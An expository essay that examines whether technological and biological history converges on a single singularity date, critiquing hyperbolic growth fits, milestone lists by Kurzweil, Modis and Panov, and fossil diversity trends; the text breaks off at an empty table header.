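# Technological acceleration and the idea of a single accumulation point

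## Growth laws, doubling times and accumulation points

Technological acceleration is the idea that the pace of technical and economic change has risen over history. The long record lends it some support. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fits one equation to world output since 10,000 BCE and notes that output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas humanity's earliest doublings perhaps took millennia. People who accept the acceleration disagree about its shape. Some hold that progress has followed a single curve that, if continued, leads to a date at which ever faster changes accumulate. Others see a few regimes, each with its own steady pace, and fairly short transitions between them. A forecaster who assumes a single curve can calculate a date from past data alone, but one who assumes a sequence of regimes also needs a theory of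 when the next regime begins.

Testing either view requires distinguishing the level, the growth rate and the doubling time. The level is the amount of something at a given time, such as the number of people alive or the goods and services produced in a year. The growth rate, g, is the proportional change in the level per year. The doubling time is how long the level takes to double. At a constant growth rate it equals 0.693/g, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, so a level growing at 3% a year doubles about every 23 years.

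People who say that something is "speeding up" often confuse larger yearly gains with a higher growth rate. An economy with steady 3% growth adds 3 units a year when its level is 100 and 6 units a year when its level is 200, so its yearly gains increase while its growth rate stays the same. This is ordinary exponential growth. Roodman (2020) cautions in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that the historical claim is the stronger one that the growth rate itself rose, on average, as the human economy got larger.

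The table compares five growth laws, where y is the level, y0 is the starting level, t is time, and c, k, s, B and K are positive constants. Logarithms are natural, and the double-exponential row is for y0 > 1.

| Growth law | Change per year, dy/dt | Level over time | Growth rate | Successive doublings | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | c | y0 + c·t | falls as y rises | each takes twice as long as the one before | no |
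| Exponential | k·y | y0·e^(k·t) | constant at k | all take equally long | no |
| Double exponential | k·y·log y | y0^(e^(k·t)) | k·log y, rising without bound | ever shorter | no |
| Hyperbolic | s·y^(1+B) | (s·B·(t* − t))^(−1/B) | s·y^B, rising without bound | each shorter by a factor of 2^B | yes, at t* |
| Logistic | k·y·(1 − y/K) | an S-curve that levels off at K | falls from near k to zero | ever longer, then none | no |

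Some of these growth laws are hard to tell apart in practice. A logistic curve looks exponential early on. At a tenth of the ceiling K, its growth rate is only a tenth below k, and few historical series are clean enough to reveal that difference. Exponential growth is a special case within the family dy/dt = k·y^r because it requires r to be exactly 1. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that economists call this a knife-edge.

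### The time left until a singularity

Of the five laws only the hyperbolic one has a date in it. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues brought it to the study of human history in 1960, with a fit to two thousand years of population figures that put infinite population on 13 November 2026. In Roodman's notation the law is

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

and dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, g = s·y^B. The feedback exponent B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to the level. With B = 0 there is no response and growth is exponential. With B = 1 the growth rate doubles whenever the level doubles. Roodman's preferred estimate for world output is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%.

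Von Foerster's group argued that a positive B requires the members of a population to affect one another. Splitting an exponentially growing population in two leaves each part growing at the same rate as the whole, so the exponential law requires no such interaction. Under the hyperbolic law, the whole grows faster than its parts would on their own, so something must pass between the members, such as inventions that others copy.

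To solve the equation, collect the y terms on one side, y^(−1−B)·dy = s·dt, and integrate from the starting level y0 at time zero. The result is

y^(−B) = y0^(−B) − s·B·t

The right-hand side falls at a steady pace and reaches zero at t* = y0^(−B)/(s·B). As y^(−B) goes to zero, y goes to infinity, and that is the finite-time singularity. Now the growth rate at the start is g = s·y0^B, so the expression for t* simplifies:

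time remaining = 1/(B·g)

The result doesn't depend on the constant s or the units of y, so it can be calculated from the current growth rate g and B alone. For g = 3% and B = 0.55, it is 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. For g = 2% and B = 1, it is 50 years. Varying Roodman's B by two standard errors either way gives a range of about 51 to 74 years for the first case, so even a seemingly precise estimate of B leaves the date uncertain by a couple of decades.

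The hyperbolic law can be tested before t*. In the 3% case, the formula puts t* 61 years away. Ten years later, only 51 years should remain, which requires the growth rate to have risen to about 3.6%. If the rate is still 3%, the formula gives 61 years again, and the predicted date has moved back by a decade. When growth is exponential, the date predicted by the hyperbolic formula recedes by one year every year.

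World output may already show a bit of this. It doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing roughly 3.6% a year. With B = 0.55, that rate puts the singularity 50 years later, around 2069. Roodman's fitted model gives a median date of 2047. The comparison is rough because the model also includes random shocks and depreciation, but much of the difference probably arises because recent growth has been slow. Roodman finds that it was below what the model would predict from the earlier record.

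### Events that crowd towards a date

Not everyone who argues for a single date works with a measured quantity. Some writers list turning points, such as the first tools, farming and printing, and look at the gaps between them. They need a definition that refers to dates only. An accumulation point is a date that infinitely many successive events crowd towards because the gaps between them shrink fast enough. In the simplest pattern, event number n happens at

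t_n = t* − T/α^n

where t* is the accumulation point, T is the time from event 0 to t*, and α is a number above 1. Each gap is then shorter than the one before by the factor α.

Suppose a quantity doubles in 8 years, then in 4, then 2, then 1, and so on. The first five doublings finish in years 8, 12, 14, 15 and 15.5. The sum 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + ... is 16, so infinitely many doublings happen before year 16. Here T is 16 and α is 2. Ord describes a 1985 toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which the first doubling takes two years, each later one takes half as long, and the series ends after four years.

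In this pattern, once a gap is over, the time left until t* is the length of that gap divided by α − 1. Two or three gaps are therefore enough to produce a date, which makes the method convenient but also suspect. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg reports a formula by Gerald Hawkins for "mindsteps", meaning fundamental shifts in human thinking. It has α = 4, and its first five terms fall at about 30,600 BCE, 6100 BCE, 11 CE, 1543 and 1926. The sequence converges on 2053. The formula has three adjustable numbers, and Sandberg points out that Hawkins had only five data points for it.

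The accumulation point depends on which events are listed. François Meyer, who proposed a law of evolutionary acceleration in 1947, used four upswings in human history that Roodman gives as 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. The gaps between them are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, so each gap is roughly two-fifths as long as the one before. With the same formula, the accumulation point falls somewhere around 2170 to 2220, more than a century after Hawkins's date.

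The two approaches, curves and lists, do meet. Under hyperbolic growth the time remaining is proportional to y^(−B), so every time the level doubles, the time remaining shrinks by a factor of 2^B. The doublings therefore happen at t* − T/2^(B·n), which is the accumulation pattern with α = 2^B. With B = 1 and 2% growth, the next doublings take 25 years, 12.5 years, 6.25 years, and they use up the 50 years exactly. With B = 0.55 and 3% growth, α is about 1.46 and the doublings take roughly 19, 13, 9 and 6 years. (The first is shorter than the usual 23 years for 3% growth because the rate is already rising while it happens.)

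Inferring a growth curve from a list of events requires the extra assumption that each event marks the same proportional increase in some underlying quantity. If every mindstep doubled that quantity, Hawkins's α of 4 would mean B = 2. But nobody has measured the quantity, so the list supports a claim about the dates of mindsteps but not about the quantity's level.

### Faster than exponential, without a date

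The gaps between events can shrink towards zero without the events accumulating at any date. Suppose the nth gap is 8/n years, which gives gaps of 8, 4, 2.67, 2 and 1.6 years. The first two gaps are the same as in the halving series, but the total passes that series' limit of 16 years at the fourth event. It then keeps rising forever, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... has no limit.

A growth curve can do the same thing. Super-exponential growth means growth that eventually overtakes every exponential, and it is tempting to assume that anything so fast must reach infinity at some date. Ord gives a simple counterexample:

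dA/dt = A·log A

The growth rate is log A, which has no upper bound, so the growth is super-exponential. If u is log A, the growth rate of A is the yearly change in u, so du/dt = u and u grows exponentially. A is then A0^(e^t), a double exponential, which soon becomes enormous but is finite at every date. If A starts at 2, it reaches 4, 8 and 16 at times log 2, log 3 and log 4, and the gaps between doublings shrink roughly as 1/n, like the terms of the series in the previous paragraph.

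The two cases differ in how long growth takes to reach infinity. At a level A, a small gain dA takes a time dA/f(A), where f(A) is the speed of growth at that level. There is a singularity if the sum of these times from the starting level to infinity is finite, and none if it is infinite. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. The function A·log A narrowly fails it, while A·(log A)² and A^1.001 both satisfy it.

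This makes it hard to predict a date from historical data, because the blow-up condition depends on how f behaves at arbitrarily large values of y, and the data cover a finite range. If monthly growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% keep rising by ten percentage points a month, the level grows as e^(0.05·t²), which has no singularity, even though the early data look hyperbolic. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of f, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. So when a fit to past data produces a t*, part of that result comes from the decision to fit a power of y. A double exponential could follow a similar curve through many of the same points and give no date. Another obstacle to a singularity arises if the generation time, which is the time one round of a feedback loop takes, cannot shrink towards zero.

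Some growth theorists think the infinity counts against the hyperbolic law. Sandberg cites two who accept only models in which knowledge neither starts from zero nor becomes infinite at a finite date, which leaves only exponential growth. Sandberg objects that this test requires a simplified model to hold over an infinite stretch of time, which no one requires of other models. A hyperbola can describe a long run of history well and then stop applying before t*, much as an exponential describes a bacterial colony until the food runs out. That seems right, but it also makes t* less informative, because t* is only a time by which the model must have failed, and the failure could come long before.

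### What people mean by "singularity"

So far, "singularity" has been used in its mathematical sense, to mean a date at which a model's value becomes infinite. Most writers on technology use it to mean something else, and the term's history explains some of the confusion.

The use of "singularity" for human history goes back to *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), a memoir of the mathematician by his friend Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalls a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. The memoir is weak evidence of what von Neumann thought, because Ulam does not date the conversation or separate von Neumann's words from his own. He also wrote it after von Neumann's death, and in a letter to Robert Oppenheimer he described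 the first draft as "written in haste" (Ulam, 1957). The passage contains no equation or forecast.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for acceleration in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more likely than not that such a machine would arrive within the twentieth century. His argument does not depend on past trends, so a smooth curve through ten thousand years of output is not evidence for or against it.

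*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) drew on both predecessors and gave the word "singularity" its popular meaning. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence, probably between 2005 and 2030. He called that event a singularity because past it "our models must be discarded", which is a claim about the limits of prediction. He thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. In a talk twelve years later, Vinge (2005) said explicitly that the word need not refer to a place where anything becomes infinite.

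Sandberg counts nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. One is infinite progress, which he says few people, if any, find plausible. He also complains that the term has led critics to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

Two examples show that the senses are independent. In one of Sandberg's models, machine intelligence improves in a straight line while human intelligence stays fixed. Nothing accelerates, yet the machines eventually overtake people, which is all that Vinge's sense requires. Ord gives the opposite case, using the average time between failures, which is how engineers measure reliability. If a machine's error rate falls steadily from 10% to zero over ten years, the average number of tasks between errors rises from 10 to 20 after five years, to 100 after nine, and to infinity at the end of the tenth. This is a true mathematical singularity, although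 the machine has only stopped making mistakes at one kind of task.

### The rival hypotheses

The competing accounts imply different shapes for a plot of a quantity's growth rate against its level, with both axes logarithmic.

If history has a single accumulation point and follows the hyperbolic law, all the points, from the earliest to the latest, lie along one rising line with slope B, and the implied t* stays the same as new data come in. A bolder claim is that biological evolution, technology and the economy all share one date. This is much riskier, and Hawkins's and Meyer's lists show how easily two sets of milestones can disagree.

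The economist Robin Hanson has modelled world output as a series of growth modes, such as farming and industry. The growth rate is roughly constant within each mode and jumps between modes. Roodman observes that an endless series of ever faster modes would also end in a singularity, so the model avoids one only if the number of modes is finite. Two or three jumps are also hard to distinguish from a continuous but uneven rise, especially when the early figures are educated guesses.

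A third possibility is that growth has settled at a stable rate, whatever it did before, so that the recent points form a flat line. The best exhibit is the United States, where Roodman puts growth in output per head at an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. Income per head rose nearly thirtyfold in that time. Had its growth rate responded to its level with a B of even one half, the rate would have gone up about fivefold. (Output per head is a different quantity from total world output, so this does not refute the 0.55.)

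The last account is eventual saturation, in which the growth rate falls as the level nears a ceiling. Some slowing looks unavoidable for anything that needs matter and energy. Sandberg argues that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light gains volume only as the cube of time, which exponential growth eventually outpaces. The case for slowing is weaker for knowledge, whose limits nobody knows. Saturation is also compatible with any of the other accounts up to some date. A quantity might grow hyperbolically through many doublings and then slow, and Ord notes that if the ceiling is high enough, a hyperbola could still be the best description of nearly all the growth.

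## Lists of milestones that converge on one date

Hawkins's mindsteps and Meyer's upswings cover only the human past. The best-known lists of turning points begin with the origin of life or earlier, so a single curve has to cover the first cells, the spread of farming and the transistor. In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) includes a chart headed "Countdown to Singularity", which plots how long ago each event happened against how long the next one took to arrive, using logarithmic scales for both. The points lie near a straight line, from a gap of two billion years between the origin of life and cells to one of fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

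Kurzweil chose those events himself, but he argues that the line doesn't depend on his choices. He plots fifteen lists together, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and they scatter around a similar line. The physicist Theodore Modis grouped matching events from such lists into 28 clusters, which he called canonical milestones. Kurzweil leaves out the Big Bang and keeps the other 27. They run from the origin of the Milky Way, 10 billion years ago, to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which Modis dates to five years before his "present" of 2000.

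At about the same time the physicist Alexander Panov was compiling a list in Moscow. Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, treats the history of life and the history of civilisation as one process and names nineteen "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life 4 billion years ago to the information revolution of 1950. (A Russian version adds the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991.) He fits them with the accumulation formula of the previous section, t_n = t* − T/α^n. Taking logarithms turns it into

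log(t* − t_n) = log T − n·log α

so if the formula holds, the logarithm of the time left falls by the same amount at each event. Panov's best fit has α = 2.67 ± 0.15, which makes each phase a bit more than a third as long as the one before. The limit date t* is 2004 ± 15.

Panov mainly used the formula to extrapolate back in time. The first phase of life on his list lasted 2.5 billion years, so the chemical evolution that led to life should have lasted 2.67 times as long, or 6.7 billion years. Extrapolating the whole fitted line gives 5.5 billion. But he cites evidence that this stage took less than 0.2 billion years on Earth. He suggests that the chemistry began on older planets and that life reached the Earth from elsewhere. A less exotic explanation is that the formula overestimates, by a factor of roughly thirty, the one interval he did not use to fit it.

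### From gaps to a fitted date

Andrey Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted an equation to the canonical milestones, which Kurzweil never did, and did the same for Panov's list. He converted each gap between milestones into a rate by dividing one by its length in years, so a gap of 50 years becomes 0.02 milestones per year. He then looked for the date t* for which a power of the time remaining, t* − t, best matched the rates.

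| List | Entries | Last entry | Fitted rate per year | Date | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis–Kurzweil | 27 | 1995 | 2.054/(2029 − t) | 2029 | 0.9989 |
| Panov | 20 | 1991 | 1.886/(2027 − t)^1.01 | 2027 | 0.9991 |

R² is the share of the variation that the curve accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit. In both equations, the wait for the next milestone is about half the time left until the date. Two billion years ago, the typical wait was a billion years. It was a thousand years at the time of the early Roman Empire and a century in 1829.

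Korotayev admits that he had serious doubts about both lists, and he still has many complaints about which events they include and how they date them. The match between the two equations changed his mind. It impressed him more because von Foerster's population curve has almost the same exponent and date, although he attributes much of the agreement in dates to coincidence.

The R² values are less impressive than they look, because the gaps in Modis's list range from 6 billion years to 45 years and any curve that gets their order of magnitude right will score close to 1. Refitting his dates with the exponent held at 1 gives an R² of 0.9989 for a singularity in 2029, 0.9986 for one in 2000 and 0.998 for one in 2100. The typical gap differs from the 2029 curve by about 20%. Nearly all of the list is useless for choosing among these dates, because moving t* by 29 years changes the distance to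 the invention of agriculture by less than 0.3%. The result therefore depends on the last few gaps, and it also depends on the fitting method. Panov fitted the sequence of dates and got 2004, while Korotayev fitted the rates for the same twenty events and got 2027.

### What the compilers expect

None of these writers thinks that infinitely many milestones will happen before 2030. Korotayev reads the date as a sign of an inflection point, after which the pace of change declines. He argues mainly by analogy with world population, which followed a hyperbola for a long time but left it in the early 1970s, decades before its own singularity. He thinks that technology and the economy have begun to slow in the same way. He may be right, but the evidence comes from outside the lists, because a hyperbola has no inflection point and neither fit indicates a slowdown.

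Modis also expects a slowdown. According to Korotayev, Modis places the fastest growth of complexity around 2000 and treats that as the midpoint of a logistic curve. Such a curve is symmetrical, so after the midpoint the gaps between milestones should lengthen again in reverse order. The last three gaps in his list are about 125, 50 and 45 years, so the next three would be something like 45, 50 and 125. David LePoire, who has modelled the same history with logistic curves, points out that half of all discoveries still lie ahead at the midpoint. But the early half of a single logistic curve is nearly exponential, and Korotayev finds that an exponential fits the list badly. A hyperbola therefore describes the listed milestones better, whether or not a slowdown follows.

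Kurzweil proposes a different theory, the law of accelerating returns, in his 2001 essay of the same name. He holds that an evolutionary process speeds up because it uses the methods produced at one stage to create the next. It also attracts more resources as it becomes more effective, which speeds it up further. In his account, any particular method, such as shrinking transistors, follows an S-curve and levels off, but a new method then takes over and overall growth continues. He and Modis agree that individual technologies saturate but disagree about whether the whole series does.

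For computing, Kurzweil puts the theory into equations. Let V be computing power per unit of cost, W the knowledge of how to build computers, and N the spending on computation. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to N·V. It follows that

dW/dt = c·N·W

where c is a constant. If spending is constant, knowledge grows exponentially. If spending itself grows exponentially, so does the growth rate of knowledge, and W is a double exponential. (The solution Kurzweil prints has t² in the exponent, which is slower than that, but his equations do imply the faster curve.) His fit to twentieth-century machines is

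log10(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

By this formula, computing power doubled about every four years in 1900 and every 1.2 years in 2000, and will double about every four months in 2100. Like Ord's double exponential, this curve has no singularity. Kurzweil accepts this, writing that growth rates remain finite and that progress will look infinite only to people with unenhanced minds.

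Kurzweil's theory doesn't match his chart. A straight line on the chart means that the gaps between milestones are proportional to the time remaining, which is the hyperbolic pattern. Kurzweil says instead that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade. If it had always done so, a gap of 5 years around 2000 would imply gaps of about 5,000 years around 1900 and 5 million years around 1800. He adds that the acceleration is itself increasing, which removes these absurd gaps but also means that one cannot calculate a date from the doubling rule. Korotayev complains that Kurzweil correctly describes a mathematical singularity, with a graph of y = 1/x, a few pages after his own chart but never notices that the two curves have the same shape. Kurzweil sets his date for the Singularity, 2045, in a chapter on computing hardware and does not derive it from the milestones.

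### What the argument needs

The lists support a future accumulation point only if four conditions hold. The milestones must be comparable, so that the gaps between them are comparable too. The list must be complete, at least for events as large as the milestones. The pattern in the gaps must come from history rather than from the compiler's choices, and it must continue.

It's hard to say what would make the milestones comparable. Modis's list counts the origin of complex cells, the first orangutan and techniques for starting fire as one milestone each, but a single entry near the end combines the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik. Splitting that entry would replace one long gap with several short ones. Merging events also affects the dates. Modis puts the entry containing the extinction of the dinosaurs at 54.6 million years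 ago, presumably because it also includes the first primates, while Panov dates the extinction to 66 million. Panov says no exact method exists for selecting biospheric revolutions and offers his list as a hypothesis. He thinks the dates could move by up to 30% without harming the analysis. The general pattern would survive such changes, but it isn't precise enough to show whether the milestones converge on 2000 or 2100.

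Modis's and Panov's lists are not complete either. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten milestones and Panov lists seven, and most of them don't correspond. Panov lists none between 4 billion and 1.5 billion years ago because he believes the biosphere had no great shocks in that period, but Modis places complex cells, atmospheric oxygen and photosynthetic plants at 2 billion years ago.

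A mechanism would help to connect the pattern with history, and Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling singularities in macroevolution*, supply a candidate. In their model new things arise by combining existing ones. With M elements there are about 2^M possible combinations, so the supply of possibilities grows much faster than M. Larger combinations are harder to achieve, and the model gives a combination of i elements a weight of α^i, with α between 0 and 1. (This α is not Panov's ratio.) Adding up all combinations gives

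dM/dt = ν·(1 + α)^M

where ν sets the time scale. Each new milestone multiplies the rate of further milestones by 1 + α, and the solution for the rate is exactly the hyperbola in Korotayev's fits. The fitted α is 0.67 for the Modis–Kurzweil list and 0.837 for Panov's, so each milestone speeds up the next by about 67% or 84%.

This shows that recombination could produce a hyperbola. But Bellina and colleagues say they know of no specific mechanism behind these transitions and chose the weights accordingly. The elements being combined are also the milestones themselves, so in the model the whole world's technology in 1995 consists of 27 items.

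Bellina and colleagues' work is more useful for judging whether the pattern can continue. Their model produces a singularity only if time is continuous. If it advances in discrete steps, M grows explosively but is finite after every step. Because the two versions diverge as the supposed singularity approaches, they warn against using the fitted parameters for long-term prediction. Real milestones surely take some minimum time. Kurzweil counts a paradigm such as the Web as adopted when a quarter of the population of advanced countries uses it, which took about a decade. Yet Korotayev's equation implies infinitely many milestones in the last decade before 2029, with the tenth after 2024 arriving only about two days before the singularity.

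### An accelerating list from a steady world

The hardest objection concerns how people choose events. Imagine a world in which something important happens every five years, always at the same pace, and a compiler who in the year 2000 sets out to list the great turning points of the last 100,000 years. There are 18,000 candidates between 100,000 and 10,000 years ago, 1,800 in the next tenfold span, then 180, then 18. The compiler wants to cover the whole period evenly on a logarithmic scale and takes one event from each span, plus one at the start:

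| Event | Years before 2000 | Gap to the next event | Gap as a share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 90,000 | 90% |
| B | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| C | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| D | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| E | 10 | – | – |

Each gap in the list is a tenth of the one before, so the list fits Panov's formula exactly, with α = 10 and an accumulation point at the year 2000. Someone who compiled a list the same way in 1500 would have found that history converged on 1500. The dates contain no information about the pace of events, which is assumed to be constant.

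Taking more events per span changes the ratio but not the date. Two events per tenfold span, evenly spaced, give α = 3.16, and three give 2.15. Panov's 2.67 corresponds to about 2.3. The actual lists can be counted in the same way, using the midpoint where Panov gives a range and putting boundary cases in the older span:

| Years before 2000 | Modis–Kurzweil entries | Panov entries |
|---|---|---|
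| 1 billion to 10 billion | 4 | 2 |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 3 | 2 |
| 10 million to 100 million | 3 | 2 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 2 | 2 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 4 | 3 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 3 | 2 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 3 | 3 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 to 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 10 | 1 | 1 |

Apart from the last century, this is almost exactly what the imaginary compiler would produce. The chart's geometry also contributes. If an event happened x years ago and the next one on the list has already happened, the gap between them can't exceed x years, so no point can lie above the diagonal. Compilers also rarely name two turning points very close together, and Modis's method of merging related events removes many short gaps. That leaves a fairly narrow band for the points to fall in.

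People choose milestones this way because they know more about recent events, care more about them and divide them more finely. A historian who would never skip from the Renaissance to the Internet can comfortably skip a hundred million years of bacterial life.

The null model doesn't show that history was steady. If milestones really did accelerate hyperbolically towards a date near the present, an honest and complete list would have the same even counts, so we can't use the lists to tell the two cases apart. Evidence for acceleration has to come from measured quantities, or from milestones chosen by a rule that is fixed in advance and applied equally to every period.

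A defender could point out that Korotayev's dates fall in the late 2020s, while Modis and Panov finished their lists in the early 2000s. The difference probably arises because both lists have few entries for the last century, with one per tenfold span instead of two or three, which lengthens the final gaps and pushes the fitted date later. Compilers may be cautious about ranking something in living memory with the origin of life. Panov's own estimate of 2004, however, is within a year or so of when he produced it.

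If the convergence date depends on when the compiler lived, older lists should converge earlier. The historian Henry Adams tried a calculation of this kind in 1909, and Korotayev reports that one version gave 1921 and another 2025. Only the 1921 date fits the null model. Meyer's 1947 list, which converges after 2150, doesn't fit it either. But the null model applies only to lists that run up to the compiler's own day, and the last upswing in Meyer's list was already two centuries old.

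### Whether the lists are independent

Kurzweil and Korotayev both reply that different people reached the same result. Kurzweil's fifteen lists agree less impressively than their number suggests, because ten are among the sources that Korotayev gives for Modis and two more are Modis's own lists from 2002 and 2003. One of the ten is a private communication from the biochemist Paul Boyer to Modis. The canonical milestones therefore summarize much the same material, and their smooth line adds little to the evidence from the fifteen lists.

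Korotayev makes a better case, arguing that lists as different as Modis's and Panov's would be unlikely to yield the same equation unless it described something real. Modis and Panov did not know of each other's work, and Korotayev finds no source that both used. Modis read works in English, while Panov relied almost entirely on Russian books and translations into Russian. Only one milestone, the origin of life, has roughly the same name and date on both lists.

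The differences between Modis's and Panov's lists count against the idea that there is an objective set of great transitions. If there were one, two careful compilers should mostly find the same events. Modis and Panov chose different events but spaced them similarly, which is what we would expect if their only common habit were to spread their choices evenly over logarithmic time.

The theory also influenced Panov's choice of milestones. For human history he adopted the periods of two Russian writers, Igor Diakonov and Sergei Kapitza. According to Panov, Diakonov had already argued that history was accelerating towards a singularity, and Kapitza had proposed an acceleration factor of 2.5 to 3. Panov presents his own factor of 2.67 as confirmation of these earlier estimates, but for human history he was partly recovering a pattern already built into the periods he adopted.

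One argument does tie the milestones to a measured quantity, world population. Korotayev cites calculations by Alexey Fomin, who found that population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between successive revolutions in the human part of Panov's list. This is close to the factor of 2.67 by which the gaps between revolutions shrink, and Korotayev takes it as evidence that population and complexity rose together. But the match is close to automatic. If population in year t is proportional to 1/(2027 − t), it grows by a factor of 2.67 whenever the time left until 2027 shrinks by that factor. Any dates spaced this way would give the same result, whether or not anything significant happened on them.

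### Milestones since the 1990s

The equations predict further milestones, and most of the period they cover has passed. Starting from the last entry in 1995, the Modis–Kurzweil equation puts the next milestones in about 2011, 2020, 2024 and the late summer of 2026. Panov's list, starting from 1991, gives roughly 2011, 2020, 2024 and 2025, then two more by October 2026. Each of these would have to be as important as the Industrial Revolution or the invention of writing.

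No agreed milestones have followed. Korotayev's 2018 re-analysis ended with the same entries from the 1990s, although his equations implied a new one around 2011. Bellina and colleagues repeated his two equations in 2025. The smartphone, gene editing and large language models are possible candidates, but nobody stated beforehand what would count as a milestone, so a supporter can choose one afterwards to fit 2011 and another to fit 2020.

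If nothing since 1995 qualifies as a milestone, the current gap is nearly 32 years, almost twice the roughly 17 years the equation predicts. No gap in Modis's list exceeds its predicted length by that much; the largest is about one and a half times the prediction. A defender of the 2029 date therefore has to name the missing milestones or accept that the curve has already failed. Modis and Korotayev can accept the failure because both expect a slowdown, but a 32-year gap doesn't prove one, since it is still shorter than the 45 years between the last two milestones on Modis's list.

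## Whether biological evolution has sped up

The claim that life and technology follow a single accelerating curve requires some biological quantity whose growth rate has risen over time. Ideally, someone would have chosen that quantity before seeing how it behaved, because the history of life has hundreds of measurable features and a few are likely to seem to accelerate by chance. The main candidates are the number of kinds of organism, the complexity of the most complex ones, and the time between major transitions, such as the appearance of the first cells with nuclei.

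### The number of marine genera

Sea animals with shells fossilise well, so they provide an unusually long record of diversity. The palaeontologist Jack Sepkoski compiled the first and last known appearances of marine genera (groups of closely related species), which lets researchers count how many were alive at a given date. In *Phanerozoic marine biodiversity follows a hyperbolic trend*, Markov and Korotayev (2007) found that a hyperbola fitted diversity over the Phanerozoic, roughly the last 540 million years, much better than an exponential or logistic curve.

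In their model, the number of genera N follows

dN/dt = k·N²

where the left side is the rate at which genera appear minus the rate at which they die out, and k is a constant. This is the hyperbolic law with B = 1. The curve has two adjustable constants, as an exponential does, so it didn't win by being more flexible. Korotayev, Markov and Grinin, in *Modeling of Biological and Social Phases of Big History*, give the fits for this count and three others:

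| Count | R², exponential | R², hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| Marine genera | 0.463 | 0.854 |
| Marine species | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Continental genera | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Marine and continental genera together | 0.67 | 0.95 |

By von Foerster's argument, B can be positive only if genera help one another. Markov and Korotayev suggest that they do so by making communities more stable. More genera worldwide mean more genera in each local community, and a declining species is more likely to recover in a more diverse community. Fewer genera then die out, so diversity grows faster. New organisms may also create niches for others.

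Even if the fit is right, it gives a different date from the milestone lists. With B = 1, the time left until t* shrinks by the same factor as the quantity grows, so a tenfold increase over 540 million years would put t* 60 million years in the future. For t* to fall in 2027, the number of genera would already have to be doubling within months.

The rise in diversity may also be partly an artefact, because younger rocks are more plentiful and better preserved, so palaeontologists find a larger share of the genera that lived recently. Alroy, Aberhan and colleagues (2008), in *Phanerozoic trends in the global diversity of marine invertebrates*, re-examined the question using data on 3.5 million fossil specimens. They reproduced the steep rise of the last 145 million years only with older methods. When they standardised the sampling and counted more robustly, they found a modest rise and no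 clear trend after the mid-Cretaceous, about 100 million years ago. Diversity in the Neogene, which began 23 million years ago, was less than twice its level in the mid-Palaeozoic, nearly 400 million years earlier. If a hyperbola with B = 1 still applied, t* would be nearly 400 million years or more in the future.

A plateau since the mid-Cretaceous looks more like logistic growth. Sepkoski divided marine animals into three great faunas, each of which grew along an S-curve and largely displaced the one before. The sum of several S-curves with rising ceilings can resemble a hyperbola, and so can steady exponential growth that mass extinctions repeatedly set back.

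Korotayev and colleagues' own description of the data fits a stepwise account. They attribute the shape of the curve mostly to slow growth in the Palaeozoic, moderate growth in the Mesozoic and fast growth in the Cenozoic. They think the first speed-up came from fewer extinctions and the second from more new genera. An earlier analysis, *Dynamics of the Marine Faunal Diversity in the Phanerozoic* (Markov, 2001), used the total duration of genera instead of their number. It found four periods of linear growth separated by crises, and the four rates formed a geometric progression.

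A year later, *Mechanisms Responsible for the Increase in the Taxonomic Diversity in the Phanerozoic* (Markov, 2002) proposed that genera appear at a rate that fluctuates around a constant and doesn't depend on diversity. Diversity can still rise if genera last longer. If ten new genera appear every million years, 300 exist at a time if each lasts 30 million years, and 600 if each lasts 60 million. The N² feedback is one possible reason for longer lifetimes, but durable genera could also accumulate as fragile ones die out.

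Probably no one chose this measure in advance. Korotayev and Markov recall a 2005 conference in Dubna, near Moscow, where they showed graphs of China's population and of marine diversity one after the other. They then explained the fossil curve by analogy with models of population growth. They seem to have known the shape of the curve before they fitted the hyperbola. If so, the good fit isn't a successful prediction.

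### The size of the functional genome

Complexity is harder to count. Total DNA is a poor guide, because some single-celled organisms have far more of it than humans do. In *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life*, Sharov (2006) therefore estimated the size of the functional, non-redundant genome, which excludes repeated copies and DNA that does nothing, for five groups of organisms. The last column below, calculated from his figures, gives the doubling time between each group and the one above it.

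| Group | Billion years ago | Functional genome, base pairs | Doubling time, million years |
|---|---|---|---|
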